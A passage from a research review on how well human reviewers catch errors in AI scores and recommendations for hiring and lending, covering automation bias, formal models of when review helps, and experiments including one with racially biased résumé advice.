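# Human review of AI advice in hiring, lending and other economic decisions: what the evidence shows about errors that get through

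## How an AI output becomes the basis of a decision

In AI decision support, an AI system gives a score, ranking, recommendation or summary to a person who makes the decision. Employers use it to sort job applications, lenders to judge who will repay, and public agencies to pick out claims for checking. The reviewer is the person who sees the output and can accept or change it, before or after it takes effect. These organisations generally count on the reviewer to catch the system's mistakes. Psychologists began to collect evidence on how often reviewers catch them in the 1990s, at first from people in simulated cockpits and only much later from recruiters and loan officers.

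An invented but ordinary case shows how a mistake gets into a hiring decision. A logistics firm advertises for a shift supervisor and receives 200 applications. Its software reads each CV, writes a three-line summary, gives a score from 0 to 100 and sorts the list. The recruiter has four hours, an average of 72 seconds per application. She reads the top 30 CVs properly, skims the summaries of the other 170 and rejects those applicants in one batch.

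One of the 170 ran a night shift for five years. His CV gives his job title as "chargehand", an old British word for a worker who leads a gang or shift, and the software did not connect the word with supervision. His summary includes the line "no supervisory experience", and he ranks 143rd with a score of 38. The recruiter sees the line, has no particular reason to doubt it, and leaves him in the batch, which the firm records as a human decision. His rejection letter gives the reason as other candidates' closer matching experience. It does not mention the summary or the score, so he does not know there is an error to correct.

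The recruiter was right that someone with no supervisory experience probably shouldn't get a supervisor's job, but was reasoning from a false premise. A false premise here means a wrong belief, about the facts or about a person's merits, on which a decision rests. It doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If forty stronger supervisors had applied, the chargehand would have lost out anyway. The number of wrong outputs therefore doesn't tell us how many applicants were wronged.

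### Four sources of a false premise

The chargehand's summary contained an untrue statement of fact. This is the easiest kind of error for a reviewer to detect, provided the CV is next to the summary or a click away. But checking every summary against its CV takes about as long as reading the CVs, which is the work the firm bought the software to avoid. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, cites earlier work which found that the harder it is to verify that a system is performing correctly, the more likely people are to trust it unduly.

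A score can also be wrong about a person when every sentence on the screen is true. Suppose the software had interpreted "chargehand" correctly and still given him 38, because few of the firm's past supervisors came from night shifts. The reviewer can read the application, form her own opinion and notice that it is far from 38, but nothing on the screen shows which judgement is right. If she rejects him, the firm won't find out later either, because it sees only how the people it hires perform. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels, and lenders have the same gap for everyone they refuse credit.

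Sometimes a model accurately predicts something that is a poor proxy for what the reviewer wants to know. Software trained on a firm's old hiring records may predict very well whom earlier recruiters invited to interview, while the current recruiter reads the score as a forecast of who would run a shift well. A lender's model may estimate the chance of a missed payment in the first year, when the loan officer wants to know whether the borrower can keep up the payments for ten years. Reviewers can't detect the mismatch from any single application. They would have to know what the developers trained the model to predict, and a column headed "suitability" makes them more likely to guess wrong.

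Software can also filter out applications before a reviewer sees them. If it had displayed only the top 30, the chargehand's CV would not have been among them, and the reviewer could not have found it however carefully they read those 30. A summary is also a filter, since every line can be accurate while the one that mattered is missing. To find such an error, a reviewer has to check what the software left out, for instance by opening a random sample of the applications it removed.

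These sources of error combine easily. In the chargehand's case, one misread word led to a false statement, a low score and a place in the part of the list that nobody read. Telling reviewers to look more carefully at the material they are shown deals with false statements, helps somewhat with bad scores, and does almost nothing about a poor proxy or a filter.

### Advice, approval and appeal

It also matters a great deal when the person comes in. When the recruiter reads the top 30 CVs with the scores beside them, the output is advice, and she still has to think about each applicant and reach her own decision even if she pays the scores little attention. For the other 170, the system has already proposed rejection and she approves it with one click, so if she pays little attention she has in effect accepted the proposal. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx,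 2026), a philosophical analysis that draws on the experimental literature, cites an earlier review's finding that excessive reliance tends to be greater when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis.

A third arrangement is review on appeal. A lender might decline small loans automatically and let applicants ask for a person to look again. The output takes effect at once, and the reviewer sees only the cases that applicants contest, which are an unrepresentative sample of the errors. Applicants don't appeal loans that were granted by mistake, and an applicant who was declined has no obvious grounds for appeal if he doesn't know that the software misread his file.

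The firm in the example used both advice and approval in the same afternoon, with the same software and the same recruiter, and no manager had chosen where in the list to switch from one to the other. The statement "A recruiter makes every decision" is true of both. Any of the three arrangements can lead to nominal review, which exists on paper but rarely changes the outcome or could change it. This is one reason legal definitions of human review matter.

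### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the AI output. Reviewers can err by overriding too rarely, too often, or in the wrong cases. Researchers have a name for each of these errors.

Automation bias means giving an automated output too much weight relative to other available information. It can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, a loan officer declines an applicant because the system flags an unpaid debt, even though the credit report in the same file shows that the applicant repaid it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the officer accepts a clumsily forged payslip that she would have questioned without the system.

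The words "other available information" matter because, for Jovchevski and colleagues, bias requires contradicting evidence within the person's reach. Someone who follows a wrong output with nothing to contradict it has made a mistake but shown no bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form, in which the person does not consult the evidence, from a strong form, in which the person is aware of it and follows the system anyway. The recruiter who never opened the chargehand's CV is at most a weak case. She would be a strong case if she had opened it, read about his five years of running a night shift, and still rejected him because of the summary. If the firm's system had kept only summaries and deleted the CVs, her decision would not count as bias, although the chargehand would still have been rejected.

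It is less clear whether having only 72 seconds per application excuses the recruiter. Jovchevski and colleagues think errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores, instead cites research on how time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects whether one blames the recruiter or the manager who gave her four hours.

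Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is giving an algorithm's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. For example, a loan officer might see the score fail badly on one customer and disregard it for the next fifty, even though it would have been more accurate than her own judgement. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants often chose the human even after seeing the algorithm do better.

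Later results are mixed. MIT's *How we really judge AI*, an account of a meta-analysis of 163 studies, contrasts the 2015 finding with a well-known 2019 paper in which people preferred advice from AI to advice from humans. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, failed to reproduce aversion in two preregistered studies and found that people discounted advice less when they believed it came from an algorithm. Some of the conflict probably arises because the studies measure different things. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose which forecaster to use, whereas in a judge-advisor study people receive advice and decide how far to move towards it. A recruiter may dislike an algorithm's ranking and still follow it. *Algorithms in selection decisions* (2024) concludes that algorithms may not be people's preferred advisers on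 whom to select, but are equally useful to them.

Selective adherence means following an AI output when it fits one's existing beliefs and overriding it when it does not. For example, a recruiter might reject a graduate of a college she thinks little of because of a score of 38, but find reasons to interview a graduate of her own university with the same score. Romeo and Conti describe a related mechanism, confirmation bias, through which users over-rely on models that reinforce their views and under-rely on models that might correct them. Selective adherence is hard to detect from averages because the recruiter's overall override rate can look reasonable even when her overrides benefit only one group.

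### The flight-simulation experiment of 1999

The experiment usually cited for automation bias used a simulated flight task, not hiring decisions. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did the task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and told them what to do. Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, *Automation*, gives the details.

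In one experiment, eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed marked points on a map, and watched four gauges for needles that strayed into the red. The trials contained 100 events that called for a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the other half had only the map and gauges. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could fail but the other instruments were always right. They planted twelve failures, six in which the aid gave no prompt for an event and six in which it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

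Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives (65%). Only one of them obeyed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a trade-press report on the published paper, gives the same three percentages.

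The omission result is the stronger of the two, because both groups faced the same events and only one had the aid. The 65% rate of following false directives has no comparison group, because the group without the aid received no directives. Skitka presents it as a descriptive baseline.

The aid improved the students' performance overall, though retellings of the experiment tend to leave this out. According to the paper's abstract, the students without automation outperformed the others, which is true of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. The aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it was wrong. An aid that failed more often, or whose rare failures outweighed the benefit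 of its successes, would have left them worse off.

The aid correctly notified the students of 94% of events, but on average they estimated about 81%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. Those who made more errors tended to believe that following the aid would make them more accurate and that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring. These correlations come from a questionnaire given afterwards to a group of about forty, but they fit the explanation Skitka and her colleagues favoured, that people use the computer's prompt instead of making the effort to look.

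The gauges were infallible, visible and quick to read, so a student who looked could have caught every planted error. The experiment shows that people miss errors even when checking is this easy, but recruiters and lenders can draw only limited conclusions from it. Hiring has no such gauge, so 65% is not an estimate of how often recruiters follow bad rankings.

### What agreement does and does not reveal

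Firms can easily measure how often reviewers agree with the system, but that rate alone is almost useless for judging whether reviewers are paying attention, because reviewers should agree when the system's output is correct.

In a hypothetical example, two recruiters review the same 200 AI recommendations to invite or reject applicants, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong. The first recruiter accepts the 180 right ones and overrides the 20 wrong ones. The second accepts all 20 wrong ones and 160 of the right ones, and overrides the other 20. Both agree with the AI 90% of the time, but the first makes no wrong decisions and the second makes 40. Two other rates differ between them. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects, which is 100% for the first recruiter and zero for the second. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer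 changes into wrong decisions, which is zero for the first and 11% for the second. Together with the system's accuracy, these rates determine whether review improves decisions.

People can override AI advice often and still do worse than if they had accepted all of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how the presentation of advice affects reliance. The AI was right on 75% of trials, and participants overrode it on 30.5%. Overrides of correct advice made up 20.8 of those 30.5 percentage points. Participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. They responded appropriately, accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, on about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted everything.

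This does not mean that people should accept all AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure trust and reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. People who go along with an accurate system will get good results, but they are only complying and have no protection when it is wrong.

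A wrong decision that matches a wrong output wasn't necessarily caused by it. The recruiter might not have known the word "chargehand" either. Experimenters can check for this by recording the person's judgement before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses that first judgement to classify the results. If the person was right and the AI wrong, switching to the AI's answer counts as over-reliance, and keeping the original judgement counts as correct self-reliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, switching counts as correct reliance on the AI, and keeping the original judgement counts as a missed chance to improve. These categories exclude an applicant whom the recruiter and the software would each have misjudged independently, and his rejection provides no evidence about automation bias.

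The logistics firm can't run this test on its own records because they include only the score of 38 and the recruiter's click. The firm has no record of what she would have thought of the CV if she had read it before seeing the score.

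## When a second look should help: the formal models

If the logistics firm knew its recruiter's catch rate and false override rate, it could calculate whether her review leads to fewer wrong decisions than accepting every output would.

### The break-even condition

Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. In a yes/no decision, such as inviting or rejecting an applicant, changing a wrong output makes it right and changing a right one makes it wrong. The errors that remain after review are the wrong outputs the reviewer missed, e(1 − c), plus the right ones she spoiled, (1 − e)f. Without her the error rate would be e, so review helps only if

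e × c > (1 − e) × f,

which means that she has to correct more decisions than she spoils.

Suppose a recruiter reviews AI outputs for 1,000 applications, correcting 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly changing 5% of the right ones. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she corrects 40 of the 100 errors but introduces 45 among the 900 right outputs, so the total rises from 100 to 105. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, she corrects 8 of the 20 errors but introduces 49 among the 980 right outputs, so the total rises from 20 to 61. Her review adds more errors in the second case because, although she is just as skilled, she has far fewer errors to correct and slightly more right outputs to get wrong.

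Her review breaks even when the AI is wrong one time in nine. In general, review reduces errors only if the share of errors caught (c), divided by the share of right outputs spoiled (f), exceeds the AI's ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. That ratio is 9 at an error rate of 10%, 49 at 2% and 99 at 1%. If she still caught 40% of the errors at the 2% rate, she could spoil no more than about 0.8% of the right outputs before her review stopped helping. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the participants' ratio of c to f was 1.4, below the 3 that the AI's accuracy required.

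Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, and they may not be. With the 2% system, the recruiter gets about six correct decisions wrong for each error she corrects, so her review is still worth having if a typical error she corrects would have done more than six times the harm of a typical error she introduces. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) weights the two kinds of mistake separately and derives the threshold at which a decision-maker should act. If lending to someone who defaults costs a bank four times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, the bank should lend only when the probability of repayment is above 80%. A refused borrower would set that threshold lower, so whether review helps depends partly on whose losses are counted.

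Some models leave out false overrides. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) write the accuracy of reviewed work as one minus the product of the AI's error rate and the chance that the reviewer misses an error. This is the formula above with f set to zero, so by assumption review can't lower accuracy. The formula is better suited to tasks where a reviewer who finds a mistake can be sure of it, such as comparing a summary with a CV, than to judging who would run a shift well.

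The formula also treats c and f as fixed. Most of the theory concerns why they move when the AI changes.

### Dell'Acqua's model of effort

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modelled a recruiter who can either rely on an AI's score or make the effort to examine the application, and then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. In the model, each applicant is either suitable or unsuitable, with a known prior probability of being suitable. The AI gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1. The AI's precision, *a*, determines how closely suitable applicants' scores cluster near 1 and unsuitable applicants' scores near 0. The density of scores is *a*·*s*^(*a*−1) for suitable applicants and *a*·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1) for unsuitable ones. When *a* = 1, both groups' scores are uniformly distributed, so the score carries no information. As *a* approaches infinity, the score becomes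 infallible.

The recruiter sees the score and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Her odds that the applicant is suitable become the prior odds multiplied by (s/(1−s))^(a−1), where s is the score and a is higher for a better system. If she starts from even odds, a score of 0.7 raises her probability that the applicant is suitable to 70% when a is 2 and to 97% when a is 5.

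She then decides whether to look. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and looking reduces her payoff by C, which is below one half (C is not the catch rate c). Looking always reveals the truth, so it is worth 1 − C. If she goes with the score instead, her expected payoff is the probability she gives the more likely answer. She therefore looks only when her probability lies between C and 1 − C. Because that probability rises with the score, the two limits correspond to a lower and an upper threshold on the score, and she goes along with the AI when the score is outside them.

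With even prior odds and C = 0.2, the model gives these results:

| Precision a | AI alone is right | Recruiter looks at scores between | Share of applications she looks at | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 and 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.20 and 0.80 | 60% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.33 and 0.67 | 26% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.41 and 0.59 | 6% | 98.8% |

Accuracy falls as the AI becomes useful, reaches a low of about 95.6% between the second and third rows, and then rises again. A middling AI is good enough that she stops looking at some cases, but it is still wrong often enough for that to matter. She never skips a case in which her chance of error is above C, so accuracy can't drop below 80% here, and in every row she and the AI together do at least as well as the AI alone. Between the first and second rows accuracy drops by four points, but she is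 better off because she looks at 40% fewer cases, and the value of her decisions minus her effort rises from 0.80 to 0.84. The firm is worse off because it wants correct decisions and doesn't bear her effort.

The starting point of 100% depends on the prior chance that an applicant is suitable. A recruiter with a worthless AI reads every application only if she is unsure about every applicant. Suppose that 5% of applicants are suitable, which is not unusual when 200 people apply for one job. With C at 0.2, she would reject them all unread and be right 95% of the time, and a better AI could not lower her accuracy below that. So Dell'Acqua's dip can occur only if the recruiter would have read the applications even with a worthless AI.

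Dell'Acqua's assumption that effort always yields the right answer is plainly false of hiring, but the main result holds without it. If looking gives the right answer 90% of the time, for the same effort, the recruiter looks only when her probability is between 30% and 70%. Accuracy then falls from 90% at a = 1 to 87% at a = 2, and rises to 92% at a = 3. Dell'Acqua expected this, noting that with imperfect effort the curve would look like a J instead of a U.

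Dell'Acqua also proves that algorithm aversion makes the joint decisions more accurate, because a recruiter who underrates the AI looks more often, and he assumes that every look uncovers the truth. Suppose instead that the score alone would be right about an applicant 95% of the time, and that a recruiter who looks goes by her own finding, which is right 90% of the time. If distrust leads her to look, the chance of error doubles from 5% to 10%. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that his assumption excludes the overconfident recruiter who overrides a system better than herself. Without that assumption, distrust helps only where the reviewer's own examination is more reliable than the output she would otherwise have accepted.

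### Pay, time and blame

Yin and her co-authors show why paying reviewers to check more carefully gets expensive as the AI improves. If pay depends on the accuracy of the finished work, checking raises a reviewer's pay only when the AI was wrong, so her expected reward for checking falls with the AI's error rate. For a fixed payment per correct decision, they prove that the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to one over the error rate, so it is at least ten times as high at a 1% error rate as at 10%. More sophisticated payment rules based on accuracy can slow this growth but can't stop it. Random spot checks don't stop it either, because the AI was probably right about the spot-checked case too. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the same problem. A rational firm facing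 these costs may put off adopting the AI, use it with no oversight, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

Even a conscientious reviewer who bears all the consequences of missed errors should check less as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from wartime search theory, in which the chance of not yet having found an error falls exponentially with the time spent looking. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute of later work. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to sort out if it gets through, she should stop once the chance that an undetected error remains has fallen to 0.85%. This threshold is the same however good the AI is. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, she reaches the threshold sooner and catches 58% of errors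 instead of 92%, so the same 0.85% of cases go out wrong. Fewer cases go out wrong only when the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point she should not check at all.

Lijo also calculates how much time misplaced trust wastes. If an AI is wrong more than 8.5% of the time and a reviewer believes it is ten times more reliable than it is, she appears to save about 12 minutes a task but loses 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. If she believes it is ten times less reliable than it is, she loses only 7 minutes. This is not good evidence for Dell'Acqua's claim about distrust, because Lijo's model assumes that the reviewer never mistakes a right output for a wrong one, so extra checking can waste her time but can't do damage. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that the drafts contained a tenth of their true errors, the AI reviewer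 checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

A reviewer can have reason to copy the AI even when checking its advice takes no effort. In the model in *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024), the decision-maker minds being wrong alone more than being wrong along with the AI. Suppose that 60% of applicants are unsuitable, that the recruiter's own judgement is right 80% of the time, and that being wrong after rejecting the AI's advice hurts her three times as much as being wrong along with it. When the AI's accuracy is slightly below 75%, her best policy is to invite an applicant only if both she and the AI favour him, and as the AI's accuracy approaches 75%, this policy gets 81% of decisions right. Once the AI passes 75%, she does best to copy it every time, and the accuracy of her decisions drops to 75%.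 At that point she invites applicants the AI favours even when she thinks they are twice as likely to be unsuitable as suitable, because she would rather share the blame.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer who works hard and has no wish to shift blame can still go wrong by misjudging how much the AI's opinion adds to her own. Suppose she starts with even odds that an applicant is suitable and finds that his CV favours him by 4 to 1, meaning that suitable applicants are four times as likely to have such a CV as unsuitable ones. The AI's assessment also favours him by 4 to 1. If the AI had used separate evidence, she could multiply the two ratios and reach odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that he is suitable. But the AI read the same CV and may have responded to the same lines in it. If its assessment adds nothing to hers, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. Treating the two assessments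 as independent when they overlap is called correlation neglect.

Here the mistake makes her overconfident but probably doesn't change her decision, since she would likely invite him at 80% too. It can change the decision when the bar is high. A lender who needs 90% certainty of repayment should refuse at 80%, but would wrongly lend if the same mistake raised the estimate to 94%. It can also change the decision when separate evidence points the other way. If a former manager's reference counts against the applicant by 6 to 1, the correct odds are 4 to 6, a 40% chance that he is suitable. A recruiter who has counted the CV twice gets 16 to 6, or 73%, and decides against the reference, which was her only independent evidence.

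A reviewer who correctly combined the AI's output with her own information could never lose by seeing that output, because she could always ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express the benefit of AI assistance as the value of what the AI adds to the reviewer's knowledge, minus the loss from using it badly. Agarwal and his co-authors found both underweighting and double counting in experiments with radiologists. They show that a reviewer who only gives the AI too little weight still gains from it, though less than she could, while one who double counts the information she shares with the AI can end up worse off than with no AI.

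Many of the same researchers then worked out when that happens. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats evidence as a pool of cues and defines overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the reviewer already has. If the reviewer ignores the overlap and otherwise gives the AI full weight, a weak AI makes her decisions worse once the overlap passes one half. At 90% overlap, the AI needs at least 80% as much information as she has to improve her decisions, and once it has about 107% as much, it does better without her. The pair beats both the reviewer alone and the AI alone only between those two points. The harm is small in absolute terms, however. If a reviewer is right 76% of the time unaided, the most harmful AI at 90% overlap lowers that to about 75%.

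Distrust plays a different role here than in Dell'Acqua's account. A reviewer who discounts the AI double-counts less, which protects her from a weak system that adds nothing new, but she also gets less from a strong one. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data on crowd workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The workers gave the AI's information little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. Those with the stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, got 85.1% of answers right, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. Double counting cannot have caused much of the loss in accuracy, since the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker model.

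A recruiter who reads the same one-page CV as the software is probably much nearer the high-overlap end of the scale, though none of these studies measured this. A larger model would not necessarily reduce the overlap. Kong and colleagues show that the expected overlap stays the same if the AI picks up more cues at random from the same pool. An AI with information from another source, such as a skills test the recruiter had not seen, would start with less overlap.

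### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

The catch rate and the false override rate are linked, since a more suspicious reviewer will raise both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect a faint signal in noise, separates suspicion from skill. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to reviewers. Each output gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong, and this impression is stronger on average when the output is wrong. Sensitivity is how far apart the impressions from wrong and right outputs are. Response bias is how strong an impression has to be before the reviewer objects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to model tasks in which job candidates check an AI's work.

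The distinction changes the verdict on the recruiter who catches 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 5% of right ones. If her impressions of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, those rates put the curves about 1.4 standard deviations apart. With the same skill, she could object less readily. Beside the AI with a 10% error rate, her best threshold would have her catch 19% of wrong outputs and spoil about 1% of right ones. That would leave 91 errors per 1,000 instead of 105, so review would improve on the AI's own 100. Beside the AI with a 2% error rate, the best threshold is so high that she would catch under 2% of errors and spoil almost nothing, reducing 20 errors per 1,000 to 19.9. Her override record would be almost identical to that of someone who accepted every output without checking. If a missed error did ten times as much harm as a spoiled decision, she should object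 more readily to this AI's outputs, catching about a third of the errors and spoiling about 3% of right outputs.

Sensitivity depends partly on the workplace. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that the reviewer has to have the relevant cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. The recruiter who reviewed the chargehand's application lacked the relevant cue because it was in a CV she did not open. Had she opened it, she might still have failed to interpret the cue correctly because she did not know the word "chargehand". Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, where the reviewer also needs a standard of fairness to judge what counts as an error.

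Experiments on visual search show that people become less ready to object when there is little to find. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that people detect fewer targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. Their false alarms also fall, as would happen with a higher threshold for objecting. They also search less, looking at fewer objects in each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of cases or fewer.

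Training does not stop people from missing rare targets, and second opinions do not always catch them. In the breast-screening study *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, when only 1% of cases had cancer, readers missed cancers that they found when half of cases did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses in one condition where 10% of items were targets. Individuals in that condition missed more than half of the targets, so adding more votes reinforced the wrong answer.

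Reviewers of AI output probably also miss more errors when errors are rare, but the 40% figure does not carry over, because searching an X-ray for a weapon is not much like searching a summary for a misread word. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as AI becomes more accurate, the remaining errors become rarer and people miss more of them, so verifying each output can take more effort. In the formula, e and c fall together. A fall in false alarms, f, should partly compensate, because a reviewer who objects less often does less harm beside a good system, though she also provides less protection when that system fails.

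### Bainbridge's argument about skill

In the models so far, the reviewer's ability is fixed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial processes, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation reduces that ability. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave operators to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Monitoring is tiring, and people do it badly. Taking over requires skills that operators used to maintain through the routine work the machine now does. Operators therefore handle the hardest cases with less practice, and they need more training than before.

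In this way, a recruiter might lose her skill at reading unusual CVs if software had shown her only conventional ones for years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues more generally that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by doing the work that the system has taken over. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that organisations often bring in an AI because human judgement was not good enough, and then appoint the same humans to correct it.

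Bainbridge's argument has no equations and gives no rate of decline, but it does consider change over time. The other models compare a reviewer using a good AI with the same reviewer using a poor one, as a short experiment would. If Bainbridge is right, a reviewer who does well in her first month with a system may do worse in her fifth year, and an hour-long experiment would miss the decline.

### What the models can and cannot establish

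Some results, including the break-even condition, follow from algebra alone. Seeing the AI's output cannot make a reviewer do worse if the reviewer wants only right decisions and combines evidence correctly. So if reviewers do worse with AI advice than without it, something is wrong with their incentives, effort or reasoning.

The models are much less help in finding out which mechanism is at work. A better AI makes the final decisions worse in Dell'Acqua's model because the reviewer saves effort, in Lagziel and Tsodikovich's because she fears being wrong alone, and in Kong and colleagues' because she counts the same evidence twice. An experiment that found only the drop in accuracy would fit all three. To tell them apart, it would also have to record whether reviewers spent less time on each case, whether they behaved differently when nobody could see that they had disagreed with the AI,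 and whether the harm shrank when the AI had evidence the reviewers lacked. The remedies differ as well. Paying recruiters to be more diligent would not help those who already read every application closely but double-count the evidence.

The numbers used in these models also have to come from outside them. The 40% and 5% in the worked example are made up, as are the costs in the other examples, and Kong and colleagues warn that estimates from crowd workers answering test questions may not transfer to hiring. Selective labels make it hard for the firm to estimate even e from its own files.

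## Experiments on hiring and lending decisions

Three experiments have measured how people choose job or loan applicants with advice from an AI, and their main results seem to conflict. Online participants in the United States followed a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time. HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany hardly followed their AI, although following it would have earned most of them more money. Freelance recruiters with a more accurate AI decided no better than those with a less accurate one. The conflict is partly real and partly due to differences in what the experimenters asked people to decide and how they counted agreement.

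### A biased AI and equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each received a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. Each participant screened applicants for four jobs, which were either all well paid (such as nurse practitioner and construction manager) or all badly paid (such as housekeeper and usher). For each job, they had four minutes to read a short description and five résumés and pick three people to interview.

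All five candidates were men, and four were qualified. Two of those four were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, signalled race. The fifth candidate had a résumé from a different occupation and served partly as an attention check.

To make the four qualified men equally good candidates, the researchers had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each job, had 40 people rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. Each history had only about five ratings, so the match was rough. The remaining differences were small for 12 of the 16 jobs and large for one, home health aide.

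The researchers simulated the AI advice by putting a green tick or a red cross beside each candidate and telling participants that an AI model had made the predictions. Everyone assessed candidates for the first job without advice. The other three jobs came in random order, one with neutral advice, one with a moderate racial bias and one with a severe bias, in which both ticks went to the same group. The moderate bias imitated that of three real language models, which had ranked the same résumés and favoured white candidates about 74% of the time for the well-paid jobs and slightly more often for the badly paid ones. Some participants saw this moderate bias and a severe one that matched American stereotypes, with ticks for white candidates in well-paid jobs and non-white candidates in badly paid ones. The rest saw both biases reversed.

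Participants who had to choose three people could not divide their choices evenly between two groups, so the researchers counted how often the majority was white. Their estimates for the well-paid jobs were:

| Advice | AI favours white candidates | Participants favour white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, pro-white | 100% | 90% |
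| Moderate, pro-non-white | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, pro-non-white | 0% | 9% |

For the low-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates 41% of the time without AI, 85% when the AI's advice was severely biased towards them and 14% when it was severely biased against them. Participants' preferences differed significantly from the AI's only when the bias was severe.

The 90% figure describes a narrow choice. Under severe bias the AI ticked two candidates and participants needed three, so they couldn't simply copy it. The researchers also discarded every screening in which someone picked the unqualified man, so the remaining screenings differed only in which of four good candidates the participant left out. Participants who ignored the advice would have been expected to leave out someone with a cross about half the time, but those given severely biased advice for the well-paid jobs did so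 about 90% of the time.

Participants who followed the AI did not choose weaker candidates, because the study made the four men equally good. When two applicants look the same and time is short, the AI's tick is a reasonable tie-break for anyone who has no reason to distrust it. The work histories contained no evidence against the tick, so much of this behaviour was not automation bias by Jovchevski and colleagues' definition. It would still do harm in a real firm, because an employer that breaks every tie in favour of white applicants will turn away many equally good people over hundreds of vacancies. Each participant saw only one screening with moderate bias, so they had no pattern to notice.

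Severe bias was easier to see because both ticks went to candidates of one race. In a statement from the University of Washington, Wilson said people were willing to accept the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". The table suggests that people resisted even obvious bias only a little, by about ten percentage points.

Rating the AI's advice as poor did little to protect participants from its influence. Among those who did so, the probability of favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs was still 44.6 percentage points lower under severe pro-non-white advice than without AI. This estimate is based on very few people, because only 8% of participants gave that rating. If they were spread evenly across the conditions, about ten of them saw that combination of job and advice.

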